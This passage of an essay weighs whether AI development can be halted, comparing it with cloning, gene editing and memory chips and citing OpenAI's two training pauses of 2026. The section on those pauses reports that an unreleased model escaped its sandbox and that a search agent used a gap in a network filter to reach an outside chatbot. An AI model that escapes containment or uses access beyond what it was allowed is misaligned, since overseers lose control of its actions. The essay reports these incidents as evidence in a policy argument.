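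Human reproductive cloning is a stronger case because, as far as anyone knows, nobody has done it. The birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996 showed that scientists could clone an adult mammal, and dozens of countries then banned cloning people. In 2018 scientists in Shanghai announced that they had cloned monkeys, but they had transferred 79 embryos to get two healthy babies. Few parents would want to take such a risk, and a cloned child would give a company or an army no advantage.

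Vinge was right that a prohibition may not restrain everyone, but one violation doesn't have to start a race, as gene editing shows. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and no wave of imitators followed.

AI differs from these technologies in ways that support the determinist's argument. It is useful in almost every industry and in war, companies already earn money from it, and anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it at little cost. Each improvement can also help to produce the next, so a lead in AI may be worth much more than having a faster airliner.

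On the other hand, training the most capable models takes enormous data centres, and only a handful of companies can make the most advanced chips or the machines that print them. A government could find and control these more easily than it could a small laboratory. That advantage shrinks over time. If the computing power needed for a given level of AI keeps falling by two-thirds a year, a training run that costs $1 billion now would cost about $37 million in three years, even if chips got no cheaper. But a halt would also slow this decline, which comes partly from the research that the halt would restrict.

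### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI twice stopped some of its own work. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* on 18 August that the company was pausing its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed environment for running models safely. According to Axios, the pause lasted two weeks and covered some reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results.

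The next incident came on 20 September. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报 (Beijing Business Today), reports that an agent meant to search for information found a gap in a network filter and used it to reach a chatbot on the internet. Monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped training and testing its newest models but kept ChatGPT running for customers. It said it would abandon the training run and start a new one with more safeguards.

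When OpenAI paused training of its latest models, it promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) dates the eleven-day pause from 20 September to 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). The company released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks afterwards.

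The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. If the length of tasks that AI can finish doubles every 3.6 months, stopping all progress for 25 days would leave that length only about 15% shorter than it would otherwise have been. The real effect was probably smaller, because OpenAI stopped only part of its work in August.

OpenAI's pauses disprove the strongest form of determinism, in which no company can stop while its rivals continue. They are weak evidence against Vinge, who could reply that a company can stop for eleven days but not for a year. OpenAI also chose when to stop and when to resume, so the pauses don't show that anyone else could have made it stop.

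A longer halt would probably require an agreement. In September Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its competitors, though Siddiqui (2026) wrote in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that it might be hard to get them to agree. Amodei had also called for slower development. We can't tell from such calls how much the companies think a lead is worth, because in both columns of the table they have a reason to prefer that everyone hold back. We would learn more from how they behaved after signing an agreement that they could secretly break.

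### Whether refusal only moves the work elsewhere

Determinists can accept that all these halts happened and reply that when one country or company refuses a technology, the work moves to another. Condon reports that President Trump gave a version of this reply in September, when he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was far ahead of China and intended to stay there.

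The best evidence for the reply would be that others do more after a halt than they would have done anyway. Researchers, investors and customers would move to rivals, the rivals would speed up, and worldwide progress would continue at its old rate. Progress would slow, though not stop, if the rivals merely carried on as before or replaced only part of the lost work. For example, if companies that do half of the world's AI research stopped, and a fifth of that research moved elsewhere, total effort would still fall by 40%.

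The 64K memory chip fits the argument that if one developer falls behind or stops, another will step in. When most American firms were late, Japanese firms took their customers, and the new generation arrived on time. Supersonic airliners are a counterexample, because no one took over the work the Americans had abandoned. The difference is that buyers badly wanted memory chips, and capable rivals were ready to supply them. AI looks more like the memory chip in both respects.

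The pauses of 2026 were too short to test the reply, and at least one rival had slowed down too. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic, after similar incidents of its own, moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training. A long halt in the United States would be a much better test. If the American lead is as large as Trump believes, a pause shorter than that lead would not let China overtake. Observers could then see whether Chinese companies sped up, carried on as before, or slowed down because they had fewer new American models to learn from.
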